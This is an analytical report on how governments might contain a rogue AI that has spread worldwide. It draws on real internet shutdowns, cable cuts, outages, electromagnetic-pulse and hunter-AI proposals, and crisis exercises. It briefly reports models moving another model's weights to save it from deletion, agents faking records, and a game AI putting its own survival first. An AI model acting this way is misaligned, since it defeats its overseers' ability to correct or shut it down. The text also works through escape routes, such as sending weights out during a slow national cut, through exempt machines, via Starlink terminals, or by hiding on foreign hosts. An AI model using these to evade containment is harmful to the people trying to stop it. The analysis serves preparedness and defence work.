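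## Observed disconnections: what real shutdowns, cable cuts and outages show

Vermeer had to estimate what a global shutdown would involve because nobody has tried one. Smaller disconnections are common. Governments cut off their own countries during protests and wars, ships' anchors break undersea cables, and a bad update at one company can stop services on several continents. Researchers elsewhere can time these events to the minute and measure how much traffic still gets through. But a rogue AI might have the time and means to find another route, which most of the people cut off in these events lacked.

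### National shutdowns

| Shutdown | Method | Speed | Loss at its deepest | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 27, 2011 | Providers withdrew their routes | Most routes gone in 20 minutes | 94 percent of address blocks | Five days |
| Iran, June 2025 | Filtering at the national gateway | In stages | About 90 percent of traffic | One to two weeks |
| Afghanistan, September 29, 2025 | Shutdown of the fiber network | Two-thirds of address blocks gone in 20 minutes | Over 99 percent of connectivity | 48 hours |
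| Iran, January 8, 2026 | Filtering at the national gateway | Over two hours | Nearly all traffic | About 17 days |
| Uganda, January 13, 2026 | Order to mobile operators | Almost at once | Nearly all traffic | Four days, then partial service until January 26 |
| Iran, February 28, 2026 | Filtering at the national gateway | Within a day | Over 99 percent of traffic | 87 days |

To shut down the internet, Egypt's government needed only a few companies to obey. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011) names four big providers on which much of the country relied. Most undersea circuits led to a single exchange building, according to *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013). One provider stayed online for almost four more days, perhaps because its customers included the stock exchange and large banks. It was probably Noor Data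 Networks, the only one of ten providers that *How Egypt shut down the internet* (Williams, 2011) reported as largely unaffected. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt appeared to keep working, so the shutdown probably did little harm abroad.

Egypt's shutdown is also the nearest thing to a test of disconnection against software that spreads by itself. When a network withdraws its routes, outsiders can no longer reach it, but its own machines may still be able to send traffic out. Dainotti and colleagues found that computers apparently infected with Conficker, a worm that searches the internet for new victims, kept probing foreign addresses during the shutdown. Other infected machines, part of a botnet that needed orders from a controller, joined a worldwide scan only after Egypt reconnected, apparently because the orders could not reach them before then.

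A rogue copy that could choose its own actions would be more like the worm, although it would normally need replies from the receiving machine to send its weights abroad. The botnet's return is a small real example of Gruetzemacher's worry about dormant copies, because the infected machines had stopped communicating during the five days without a connection but were still infected.

Iran's government can cut its internet providers off from the rest of the world without their help, because they connect mainly through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A second, smaller gateway mostly serves universities. In 2019 the authorities withdrew many routes. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) shows that in 2026 they left the routes in place and discarded the traffic at the gateway. State, commercial and mobile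 networks run by different organizations lost between 94 and 99 percent of their visible machines in January 2026.

That cut was fast for a government, but it took more than two hours, which is a long time for a computer. PPC Land (2026), citing data from the network company Cloudflare, reported that traffic fell by nearly 90 percent in the first half hour, starting at 16:30 UTC. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that removing the rest took until about 18:45. An AI with a fast connection might have got a copy of its weights out in that time. It would also have had warning, because Iran had withdrawn its routes for the newer type of internet address almost five hours before the cut began, and local disruptions had begun on December 29.

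Iran's method also misleads outside observers. Because the routes stayed in place, monitors that track only routes missed both shutdowns of 2026. Scans that count responding machines found about 3.6 times as many after each shutdown as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to gateway equipment that was sending fake replies. If states ever agreed to isolate a country in an AI emergency, they would need several independent kinds of measurement to check that it had happened.

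### What still got through

Iran left its routes in place so that it could exempt selected people. Filter.Watch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) describes "white" SIM cards that gave chosen individuals full access, while larger institutions were connected at their premises. Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) reports that by the seventh week of the second shutdown, state-backed operators were selling "Pro" access and traffic was growing steadily. People also shared these connections, which led the government to crack down.

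The exemptions kept some of the economy running, but they would be a serious weakness against a rogue AI. An AI that hijacked any exempt machine could use its connection to send traffic out of the country. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this kind of attack plausible.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) found that blocking everything except approved users defeated the usual tools for evading censorship, because those tools need an ordinary connection to start from. In June 2025, when the blocking was looser, millions of Iranians kept partial access. In January 2026, some people turned to Bluetooth apps that work without the internet. More than 72,000 people downloaded one of them, Noghteha, in three days.

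Satellites provided a more useful route abroad. Civil rights groups had helped smuggle in about 50,000 Starlink terminals since 2022. The government jammed them, and in some areas up to 80 percent of the data was lost at times, but in others the connections worked almost normally. Fifty thousand terminals are only one for every 1,800 Iranians, so most people stayed offline. An AI would need far fewer. If it split a terabyte file between a hundred terminals, each sending 20 megabits a second, it could send the whole file in a little over an hour. It would first have to gain control of the terminals, which would be difficult but would not require anyone to restore the country's connection.

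The shutdown in Afghanistan was also incomplete. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, found that three providers still announced eight small blocks of addresses at the end of the first day, about 2,000 addresses in all. Some of the routes ran through Pakistan's national carrier and others through an American company. Such measurements also miss people near a border who connect to a foreign mast with a foreign SIM card, because they look like users of the neighboring country's network.

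Some apparent leaks in national shutdowns were connections to machines abroad. Outsiders could still reach ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, during Iran's 2026 shutdown, but about 98 percent of the routes to it ended at sites outside the country. An AI running on a similar service could lose every machine in one country and still have its machines in other countries.

### The human cost

Afghanistan provides the clearest record of what a total cut does to people. The Taliban shut down the fiber network at about 5 p.m. on September 29, 2025, which also stopped mobile calls and text messages. The United Nations mission there (UNAMA) later interviewed 111 people in 32 of the 34 provinces for its report *Out of reach* (2025). A doctor in Badghis said five malnourished children died on the first night because the hospital was short of staff and could not call in doctors. A health worker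 in Zabul said three children died because the hospital could not contact relatives to bring blood. A hospital in Laghman could not call a replacement ambulance for a pregnant woman who was bleeding heavily, and her baby died.

These individual accounts are not a national count, and the interviewers did not try to estimate how many people would have died anyway. But the same failures probably happened in hospitals they did not visit. The shutdown also grounded flights, and Dawn reported that banking had frozen and relatives abroad could not send money.

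The authorities had also damaged their own communications, and police fell back on high-frequency radio and motorcycle messengers. Nobody had told the public why the network was down, and rumors spread that American troops had landed at Bagram or that there had been a coup. If officials cut networks to stop an AI, announcing the shutdown in advance would let hospitals prepare and would calm the public, but it could also warn the AI.

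Estimates of economic loss are less solid. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* (2026) put the cost of the January shutdown at 5 trillion rials a day. Iran's communications minister has said that about ten million Iranians depend on the digital economy, which better indicates how many people a long shutdown can hurt. The damage also continues after the order to reconnect. On May 26, the first day of restoration, Iranian traffic reached only 40 percent of its peak for the year, and more than 90 percent of web requests came from Tehran, according to Cloudflare (2026).

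### The danger of preparing to disconnect

Iran has spent more than a decade building a domestic network that can keep government and critical services running while the country is cut off from the world. Gruetzemacher's proposal to divide networks into segments is technically similar. Madory argues that Iran's preparations make shutdowns less damaging for the people who order them, and therefore more likely. That risk is the main objection to building such a capability anywhere.

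Iran's government justified the 2026 wartime shutdown as a defense against spying and cyberattacks, but it gave full access to officials and diplomats, who were more likely targets than the public. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported in late June that people still found it extremely hard to reach Instagram and TikTok, even with tools for evading censorship. In October the American organization Freedom House cut Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, according to Radio Farda (2026).

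Other governments have given little reason to trust them either. On January 5, Ugandan authorities called claims that they would block the internet during the election "false, misleading". Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) records that they blocked it eight days later. In TechRadar's *Afghanistan completely shuts down the internet*, Felicia Anthonio of Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns against shutdowns, described the Afghan shutdown as an attempt to silence dissent and hide abuses.

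The objection has limits, because a lack of preparation does not stop a determined government. The Taliban cut off all of Afghanistan without a prepared domestic network to soften the damage. Being unprepared mainly makes a shutdown more harmful. The risk of abuse is probably greater where the officials who declare the emergency also decide when it ends. The UN human rights office says that any restriction must be lawful, necessary and proportionate (OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Spokesperson Jeremy Laurence on far-reaching human rights impact*). A shutdown against an AI could meet that test on the first day but fail it a month later if officials kept it in place because it was convenient.

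### Broken cables and failed power grids

The Republic of Congo lost most of its internet traffic twice within three months, first by accident and then probably by government order. On January 2, 2026, damage to a West African undersea cable cut traffic by 82 percent. The national telecom company switched to backup connections, and traffic was back to normal in 63 hours. On March 15, the day of a presidential election, traffic fell to almost nothing for about 60 hours. The authorities gave no explanation, but they had shut down the internet during the previous two presidential elections. The cable damage cut less traffic, even though the cable was one of the country's most important links, because nobody was trying to close the remaining routes.

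Countries with more cables lose much less. In February 2024 three cables broke in the Red Sea, probably because a ship that Houthi forces had attacked dragged its anchor across them. The Hong Kong carrier HGC estimated that this affected a quarter of the traffic between Asia and Europe. Carriers rerouted the traffic through other cables, over land across Asia, and east across the Pacific. One of the three cables returned to service only in July. In September 2025 more cables broke near Jeddah, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays on traffic through the Middle East while it rerouted the data.

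Baltic repairs were quicker. In November 2024 two cables broke within about a day of each other, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Lithuania and Sweden. Repair ships had both working again before the end of the month, and most users noticed little.

This resilience would make a rogue AI harder to contain, because the same networks would reroute its traffic too. Defenders who cut cables would also face slow repairs after the emergency ended, whereas a government that filters traffic at a gateway can restore it with a command.

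National blackouts give a rough idea of what cutting off a country's electricity would do. When Cuba's grid collapsed completely on March 16, 2026, Cloudflare measured a fall in internet traffic of about 65 percent. After another collapse five days later, traffic fell by as much as 77 percent. Roughly a quarter to a third of normal traffic therefore continued, presumably on batteries, generators and the mobile masts that still had power. Cuba has few data centers, and a country with many would probably keep more of its computing running.

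Power failures also cross borders. On January 31, a fault on lines linking Romania, Moldova and Ukraine cut internet traffic by up to 46 percent in Moldova and two Ukrainian regions. A government that shut down its grid to stop an AI could black out a neighbor that had not agreed.

### When a central company fails

Much of the internet now depends on a few companies, and their failures have reached further than most cable breaks. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated system for managing domain names left a major database service in Northern Virginia without a working address, so other programs could not find it even though its machines were running. Many of Amazon's own services relied on that database, and for most of a day the outage disrupted banks, games, messaging apps and even the temperature controls on one brand of internet-connected bed around the world.

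On November 18, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had an outage. A file that its software used to recognize automated visitors had grown too large, and the software crashed when it loaded the file. ChatGPT and the social network X were among the services that stopped working. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on another company's machines, happened to fail at about the same time. They restored most traffic after about three hours.

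These two outages show that a few companies could disconnect a large part of the world's online services within minutes, without help from exchanges or cable owners. Even the companies' own engineers had not foreseen everything that would break, so a government ordering such a cut would know even less about what it was switching off. Cloudflare's expert team also mistook its own bug for an attack. Officials could similarly mistake an ordinary outage for a rogue AI and shut down services that were about to recover.

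Cutting off one of these companies would do less to an AI that also runs on machines elsewhere. In March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Connections to the affected regions failed at higher rates for several days, but customers with copies elsewhere could carry on. Amazon advised customers to back up their data or move their work to other regions, and a rogue AI would try to do the same.

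### Cutting off an opponent that looks for other routes

The shutdowns in Egypt, Iran and Afghanistan are strong evidence that a government can disconnect its country in minutes or hours if its international traffic passes through a few companies it controls. They are weaker evidence about the United States or Germany, where the government would have to deal with many independent carriers. Uganda's case is slightly more encouraging because its regulator instructed the mobile operators and they complied, but Uganda has few large operators, and they depend on the state for their licenses.

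In every case, the people looking for another route were private citizens with little equipment, yet some got through. An AI could test thousands of routes at once and might have prepared several before the cut. It also needs much less traffic than a population does. A shutdown that removes 99 percent of a country's traffic achieves the government's aim, but the remaining 1 percent could be enough for copies of the AI to coordinate, and perhaps to spread over several days.

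A domestic network creates a second problem. Iran's was mostly meant to keep working during a shutdown, so copies of the AI on Iranian machines could have kept communicating with each other through it. Defenders could cut that network too, as Iran briefly did in January, but hospitals and banks would then lose the protection that justified building it.

No shutdown so far has depended on several states acting together. Iran did try to get other countries to cut off Starlink's satellite service in Iran, and from 2023 it complained to the Radio Regulations Board, a United Nations body that interprets the rules on satellite transmissions. In November 2025 the board strongly urged Norway, which along with the United States is responsible for Starlink's registration, to have the operator disable its terminals in Iran immediately. The board can't enforce its decisions, and Starlink was still working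 in Iran during the shutdown two months later.

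## Desk studies of last resorts: electromagnetic pulse, strikes, and AI sent against AI

No government has had to cut off an opponent that spreads worldwide and resists, so the most extreme proposals exist only on paper. Vermeer examines a global internet shutdown and two options that the United States might attempt alone: nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, and AI programs sent to fight the rogue one.

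### Nuclear explosions in space

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and their movement produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first of the pulse's three phases is over within about a millionth of a second, the second resembles lightning, and the third is slower and drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer focuses on the first phase because it does the most direct harm to electronics.

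The fast phase creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. Engineers use a benchmark of 50,000 volts per meter for its peak strength. At that level, a one-centimeter antenna picks up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which can destroy the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so a device on a long cable is at greater risk.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows cuts the field tenfold, which would leave 50 volts in the same antenna. Masonry and concrete weaken it less, but still noticeably. Many modern devices are also protected against static shocks. Data centers, the most likely targets, may therefore be among the better-protected places.

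Vermeer sees no practical way to learn how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific. It knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, hundreds of miles away, according to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*. Those effects on the long wires of 1962 reveal little about what a pulse would do to servers inside a modern building.

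The number of explosions needed is easier to estimate. One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but over most of that area the field is less than half its peak. It exceeds three-quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The atmosphere needs an unknown time to recover after each explosion, so they could not all happen at once. The delays would give warning to an AI with copies in places not yet hit.

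The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and it assumes that defenders know which tenth to choose. If they know where the copies are, they can probably do something less destructive, such as cutting power to a group of data centers. Otherwise, the AI could keep running in the nine-tenths of the land left uncovered.

Vermeer argues that a pulse would be worth using only if four assumptions all held:

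1. Fields near the peak would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI depends on.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
3. The pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt the people trying to stop it.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

The second condition is probably the easiest to meet, since the American stockpile holds several thousand warheads, though not all would suit the task. The third is much harder. A pulse might damage the power grid most, but a data center with working generators can run for days without grid power. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people were left without the computers and communications they needed to fight it.

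The fourth undermines the reason for choosing a pulse, which was that one state could use it alone. Vermeer warns that without prior communication, the launches would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Russia and China would have to believe, within minutes, that the target was software. Washington would need its rivals to hold their fire, and a first phone call is unlikely to persuade them.

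Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. Gruetzemacher mentions it as one possible way to cause the widest class of shutdown, while discussing cases where nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. But if American officials could not reach their own utilities, they would probably have trouble reaching Moscow and Beijing too.

### Programs that compete with a rogue AI or hunt it

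Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that defenders might release. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search machines for the rogue AI and remove it.

Either program would have to break into machines and stay there. Vermeer assumes that defenders could develop this ability, because a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would already have it. A recent experiment makes the assumption more plausible. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm that spread by itself through an isolated test network, using a model small enough to run on a single chip. Individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept trying until an attack worked.

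Digital vermin would also have to modify themselves quickly enough to compete. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch for use after the crisis, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

A hunter would have to be strong enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. A rogue AI could outpace a hunter that needed a person to approve each step. If the hunter needed no approval, defenders would have released a second AI that breaks into other people's computers on its own. Vermeer calls both designs "tool AI", meaning narrow models with their independence removed or restricted, but that description hardly fits a program that can defeat such an opponent. The hunter might also refuse its task, since models in one experiment moved another model's weights to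 save it from deletion. Vox reports that Nate Soares, coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is even more skeptical than Vermeer about using AI to keep AI in check.

Defenders would have a large advantage in computing power, because they could run their AI on whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the defenders' AI under control, if an AI's ability depends mainly on computing power.

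An older debate about ordinary computer worms helps show how much that advantage matters. *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) simulated a worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines and a counter-worm that spread equally fast and protected every machine it reached first. When defenders released the counter-worm from one machine after the original had infected just 30, it saved less than 3 percent of the machines in the typical run, because two programs that multiply at the same rate keep roughly the same ratio, here 30 to 1. Even if both started at the same moment, the counter-worm would be expected to save only half.

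By the same reasoning, data centers could help. If a rogue AI were spreading from 1,000 machines and defenders launched equally fast hunters from 10,000, the hunters would reach about ten of every eleven remaining machines first. Defenders would need to have built and tested the hunter beforehand.

Removing an intruder from a machine is harder than getting there first. Weaver and Ellis point out that attackers commonly repair the flaw they used, to keep competitors out, so a hunter would need a different way in. Counter-worms can also do damage. Welchia removed the Blaster worm and installed the missing software fix, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps network, which Blaster had not done. It also left a hidden entrance on the machines it cleaned, so its makers may not have meant well.

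The nearest official precedent is much less drastic. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had infected thousands of computers with a program called PlugX. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of a server that sent PlugX its commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Sekoia and French police found that they could send PlugX a command to delete itself. The US Justice Department obtained nine court warrants, the first in August 2024, and by early January 2025 the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The cleanup took more than a year after Sekoia gained control of the server, even though PlugX had a self-delete command, which a rogue AI would not have.

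The American warrants covered only machines in the United States. A hunter that crossed borders without permission would break the law in the countries it entered, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a state could treat serious damage from even a government-approved worm as an act of war. They recommend software that owners install in advance to receive fixes. Governments could similarly agree in advance on whose machines a hunter may enter, although a rogue AI might disable the software that lets it in.

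Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would use hunters only after containment, because hunters cannot quickly cut an AI off from the machines, networks and power it depends on. Containment would give defenders more time, but if it meant cutting the network, the hunters could not travel either. Vermeer sketches a layered defense that releases the AI tools first, then shuts down the internet, and keeps the pulse as the last resort. The pulse might also destroy the data centers that gave the hunters their advantage.

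### Strikes on data centers abroad

Vermeer briefly considered missile strikes and microwave weapons but left them out because they would be hard to use on a global scale. That seems right for situation (c), with copies on unknown machines in many countries. A strike could matter in situation (b), if a copy were running at a known site in a country that refused to shut it down. Backup generators limit the effect of a grid cut but do not protect a building from a missile.

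Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). A strike can take a site offline without hitting its servers, because much of the cooling and power equipment stands outside. Six months after the attacks, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Customers who had kept their data only in that zone lost access to it. A strike can therefore put a site out of use for good, but it would not stop an AI with a copy elsewhere.

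The best-known argument for attacking foreign data centers is about deterring states, not stopping a rogue AI that is already spreading. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, or risked losing control of it, its rivals would sabotage the project. Because every state would expect this, none would dare to race ahead. The sabotage could escalate from spying to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

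They also think a state could not protect itself by building data centers underground. Nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The United Arab Emirates is considering it anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

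This theory is about deterring governments, and the sabotage it describes would mostly happen before an AI escaped. A large training project is a fixed and visible target, and the government behind it can call it off. A spreading AI needs only a few chips at each site, and it may be running in a country whose government had no part in building it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that once a powerful AI is let loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". The standoff they describe could still make an escape less likely by slowing the riskiest projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) casts doubt on even that, because attacks might not do enough damage and advances in chips and algorithms would probably make the standoff temporary.

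A standoff based on sabotage could also make an emergency harder to manage. If two states had spent years breaking into each other's data centers, each would have good reason to distrust the other's sudden request to switch off a data center. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" that several states would operate together, but only in passing and without a design.

### Whether RAND's conclusions follow

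Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of good responses makes preventing such a crisis especially important.

The judgment about existing tools follows for the three options Vermeer examined in the severe emergency the paper assumes, but not for the many measures the paper excluded, such as cutting power to particular data centers or dividing networks into segments. Requiring that one state be able to act quickly worldwide rules out most precise measures, because they need help from an owner or a government. Vermeer acknowledges that the selection was narrow and suggests further study of alternatives, including strikes and hardware-based options.

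A disaster with no good remedy is worth more effort to prevent, but that is no reason to neglect preparation. Vermeer also does not compare the value of different preventive measures. Vermeer told Vox that an extinction-scale catastrophe is improbable, but that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

Even if every option that one state can carry out alone would fail, that would not be enough to justify coordination, because joint options might fail too and the paper did not test any. Vermeer claims only that earlier planning could make more options available, which is reasonable. The details of the three options support coordination better, because the United States could not truly carry out any of them alone. A pulse requires other nuclear powers not to retaliate, a worldwide internet shutdown requires companies and operators in other countries to take part, and a hunter would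 have to enter machines in other countries. In all three cases, Washington would need other governments' cooperation, or at least their restraint, and would have very little time to get it once the emergency began.

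## Simulated crises: what people decided when they played it out

Vermeer's study begins after the United States has decided to act against a rogue AI. Before that, officials would have to work out what was happening, agree on how serious it was and decide whom to call. The best available evidence on how they might do this comes from tabletop exercises, in which organizers give people roles, tell them about an invented crisis and record what they decide.

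### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator chaired the meeting as National Security Advisor.

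Fifty people took part, with a new group for each run. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the principal level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The third group had only one official, while all eleven members of the fourth were officials, so findings that came up in every run probably don't reflect only how analysts think.

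In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take control of factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

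### Who was behind the attack

All four groups tried to work out who had attacked, because the answer changed what they should do. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The first and third responses conflict, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation.

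Suppose officials thought there was a 50 percent chance that China was responsible, a 30 percent chance that a rogue AI was, and a 20 percent chance that terrorists were. If they acted on the most likely explanation, there would be a 50 percent chance that they were wrong and had antagonized a government whose help they wanted.

The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps don't require accusing anyone. They would not stop an AI that had already spread widely, but they might slow it down.

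The organizers revealed the attacker after a fictional week. If copies doubled every day, as in the earlier illustration, there would be 128 times as many by the end of that week. Real investigators might need longer. In July, Hugging Face took about nine days to learn whose agents had broken in. An AI that wanted to delay its pursuers might also fake records, as OpenAI's agents did, and use them to implicate a foreign government.

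### What the players wanted and did not have

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The discussion shows that a committee could come up with the idea of using a pulse within two hours. It is not evidence that a pulse would work, because the players only made recommendations and the organizers did not simulate the results.

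Players also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted that the government could do it in practice, even if it had the legal power. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to switch off only those, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. The government would also have had to ask the owners of the affected networks what the AI was doing. Many of the robots might be imported, so some of the companies the government needed to reach could be abroad.

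Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed players toward more aggressive and disruptive measures. This is worrying because uncertainty is greatest in the first hours, when officials are also least able to target their measures precisely.

In the second turn, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital but hard to arrange in the time available. They wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up and used before any crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency, although a military alert could easily spoil a request for help. Nobody played China, so the exercise could not show whether Beijing would have answered or believed the Americans.

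Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too. This matters because the other groups' plans also relied on contacting companies and foreign governments. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

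The exercise's most reliable finding is that plans and contacts were missing, because people who had held such jobs asked for them and did not know of any. Classified plans might exist that officials could not mention, but participants in a different exercise also had the impression that there were none. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes that exercise, held in Washington that April, in which players had to respond to unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference. One player, Peter Huang, said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every threat.

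### Games based on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a 2025 forecast, told as a story, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. The team behind it also runs games in which players try to reach other endings. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with a dozen players, whose roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole AI safety community. Each thirty-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival before the good of humanity if the two conflicted. Adler concedes that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans, so a game with a human playing the AI may make it look easier to stop than it really would be.

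Even so, players in another game, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience, thought they had lost to the AI after taking about the most drastic step open to them. One player later said that the AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players shut down AI internationally and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

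The game illustrates Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and eradication. The players did not play out the AI's return, but at the end they largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else. The delay probably did more harm than any failure to unplug enough machines, because it gave the AI time to hide. The players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one.

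Another player compared two games. In the first, a competent US government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, the other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which had much more computing power, and could not persuade even Brazil, an economic partner, to back its proposal. During this game, missile strikes on data centers destroyed much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories even more important, because each month's output was a larger share of what remained.

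Two games are far too few to show that only Washington could lead such an agreement, and the second game began just nine months before superintelligence. But the contrast between them suggests that a worried government needs bargaining power, and that this is easier to build before an emergency.

### What officials rehearsed in 2026

No government appears to have published the results of an exercise about a rogue AI in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila designed them. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members.

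Humans directed the AI in these exercises. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT's developer but none over a model that anyone could download.

Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem because no one had agreed in advance on what would count as a crisis. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Both problems could arise with a rogue AI. The officials needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and players disagreed about whether to share intelligence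 only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries.

Members of Congress also rehearsed an AI-related emergency, but with a state as the attacker. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which they responded to simulated Chinese attacks on US infrastructure.

In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in February how the government coordinated its preparations for AI loss of control. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* with a list of research projects but mentioned no exercise or coordinating body. After the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, described £115 million for two programs, one of which will build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office announced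 work on how to handle such incidents in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It expects they could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments usually plan for.

Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that companies are rehearsing too, but mainly for the public backlash that would follow a catastrophe.

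### Time, contacts and drastic measures

The Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon* describes a Harvard simulation in which an AI started a missile launch and a clock counted down from fifty seconds. Players shouted questions about how to shut the system down, whether Russia and China could see the launch, and how to signal that it was an error.

| Exercise | Time to act | Other governments | Drastic measures |
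|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | Organizers moved the story on by a week | All groups wanted China's help and an existing back channel | Players discussed options up to electromagnetic pulse |
| Washington game | A few months of game time | Players arranged an international shutdown | Players unplugged all servers |
| Game with a worried China | Nine months of game time before superintelligence | China sought support from other states, including Brazil, and failed | Missile strikes destroyed data centers |
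| Three European exercises | Debate over what counted as a crisis delayed action | Players disagreed about informing potential adversaries | The published findings mention none |
| Red Horizon | Fifty seconds | Players wanted to signal an error to Russia and China | Players tried to cancel weapons systems worldwide |

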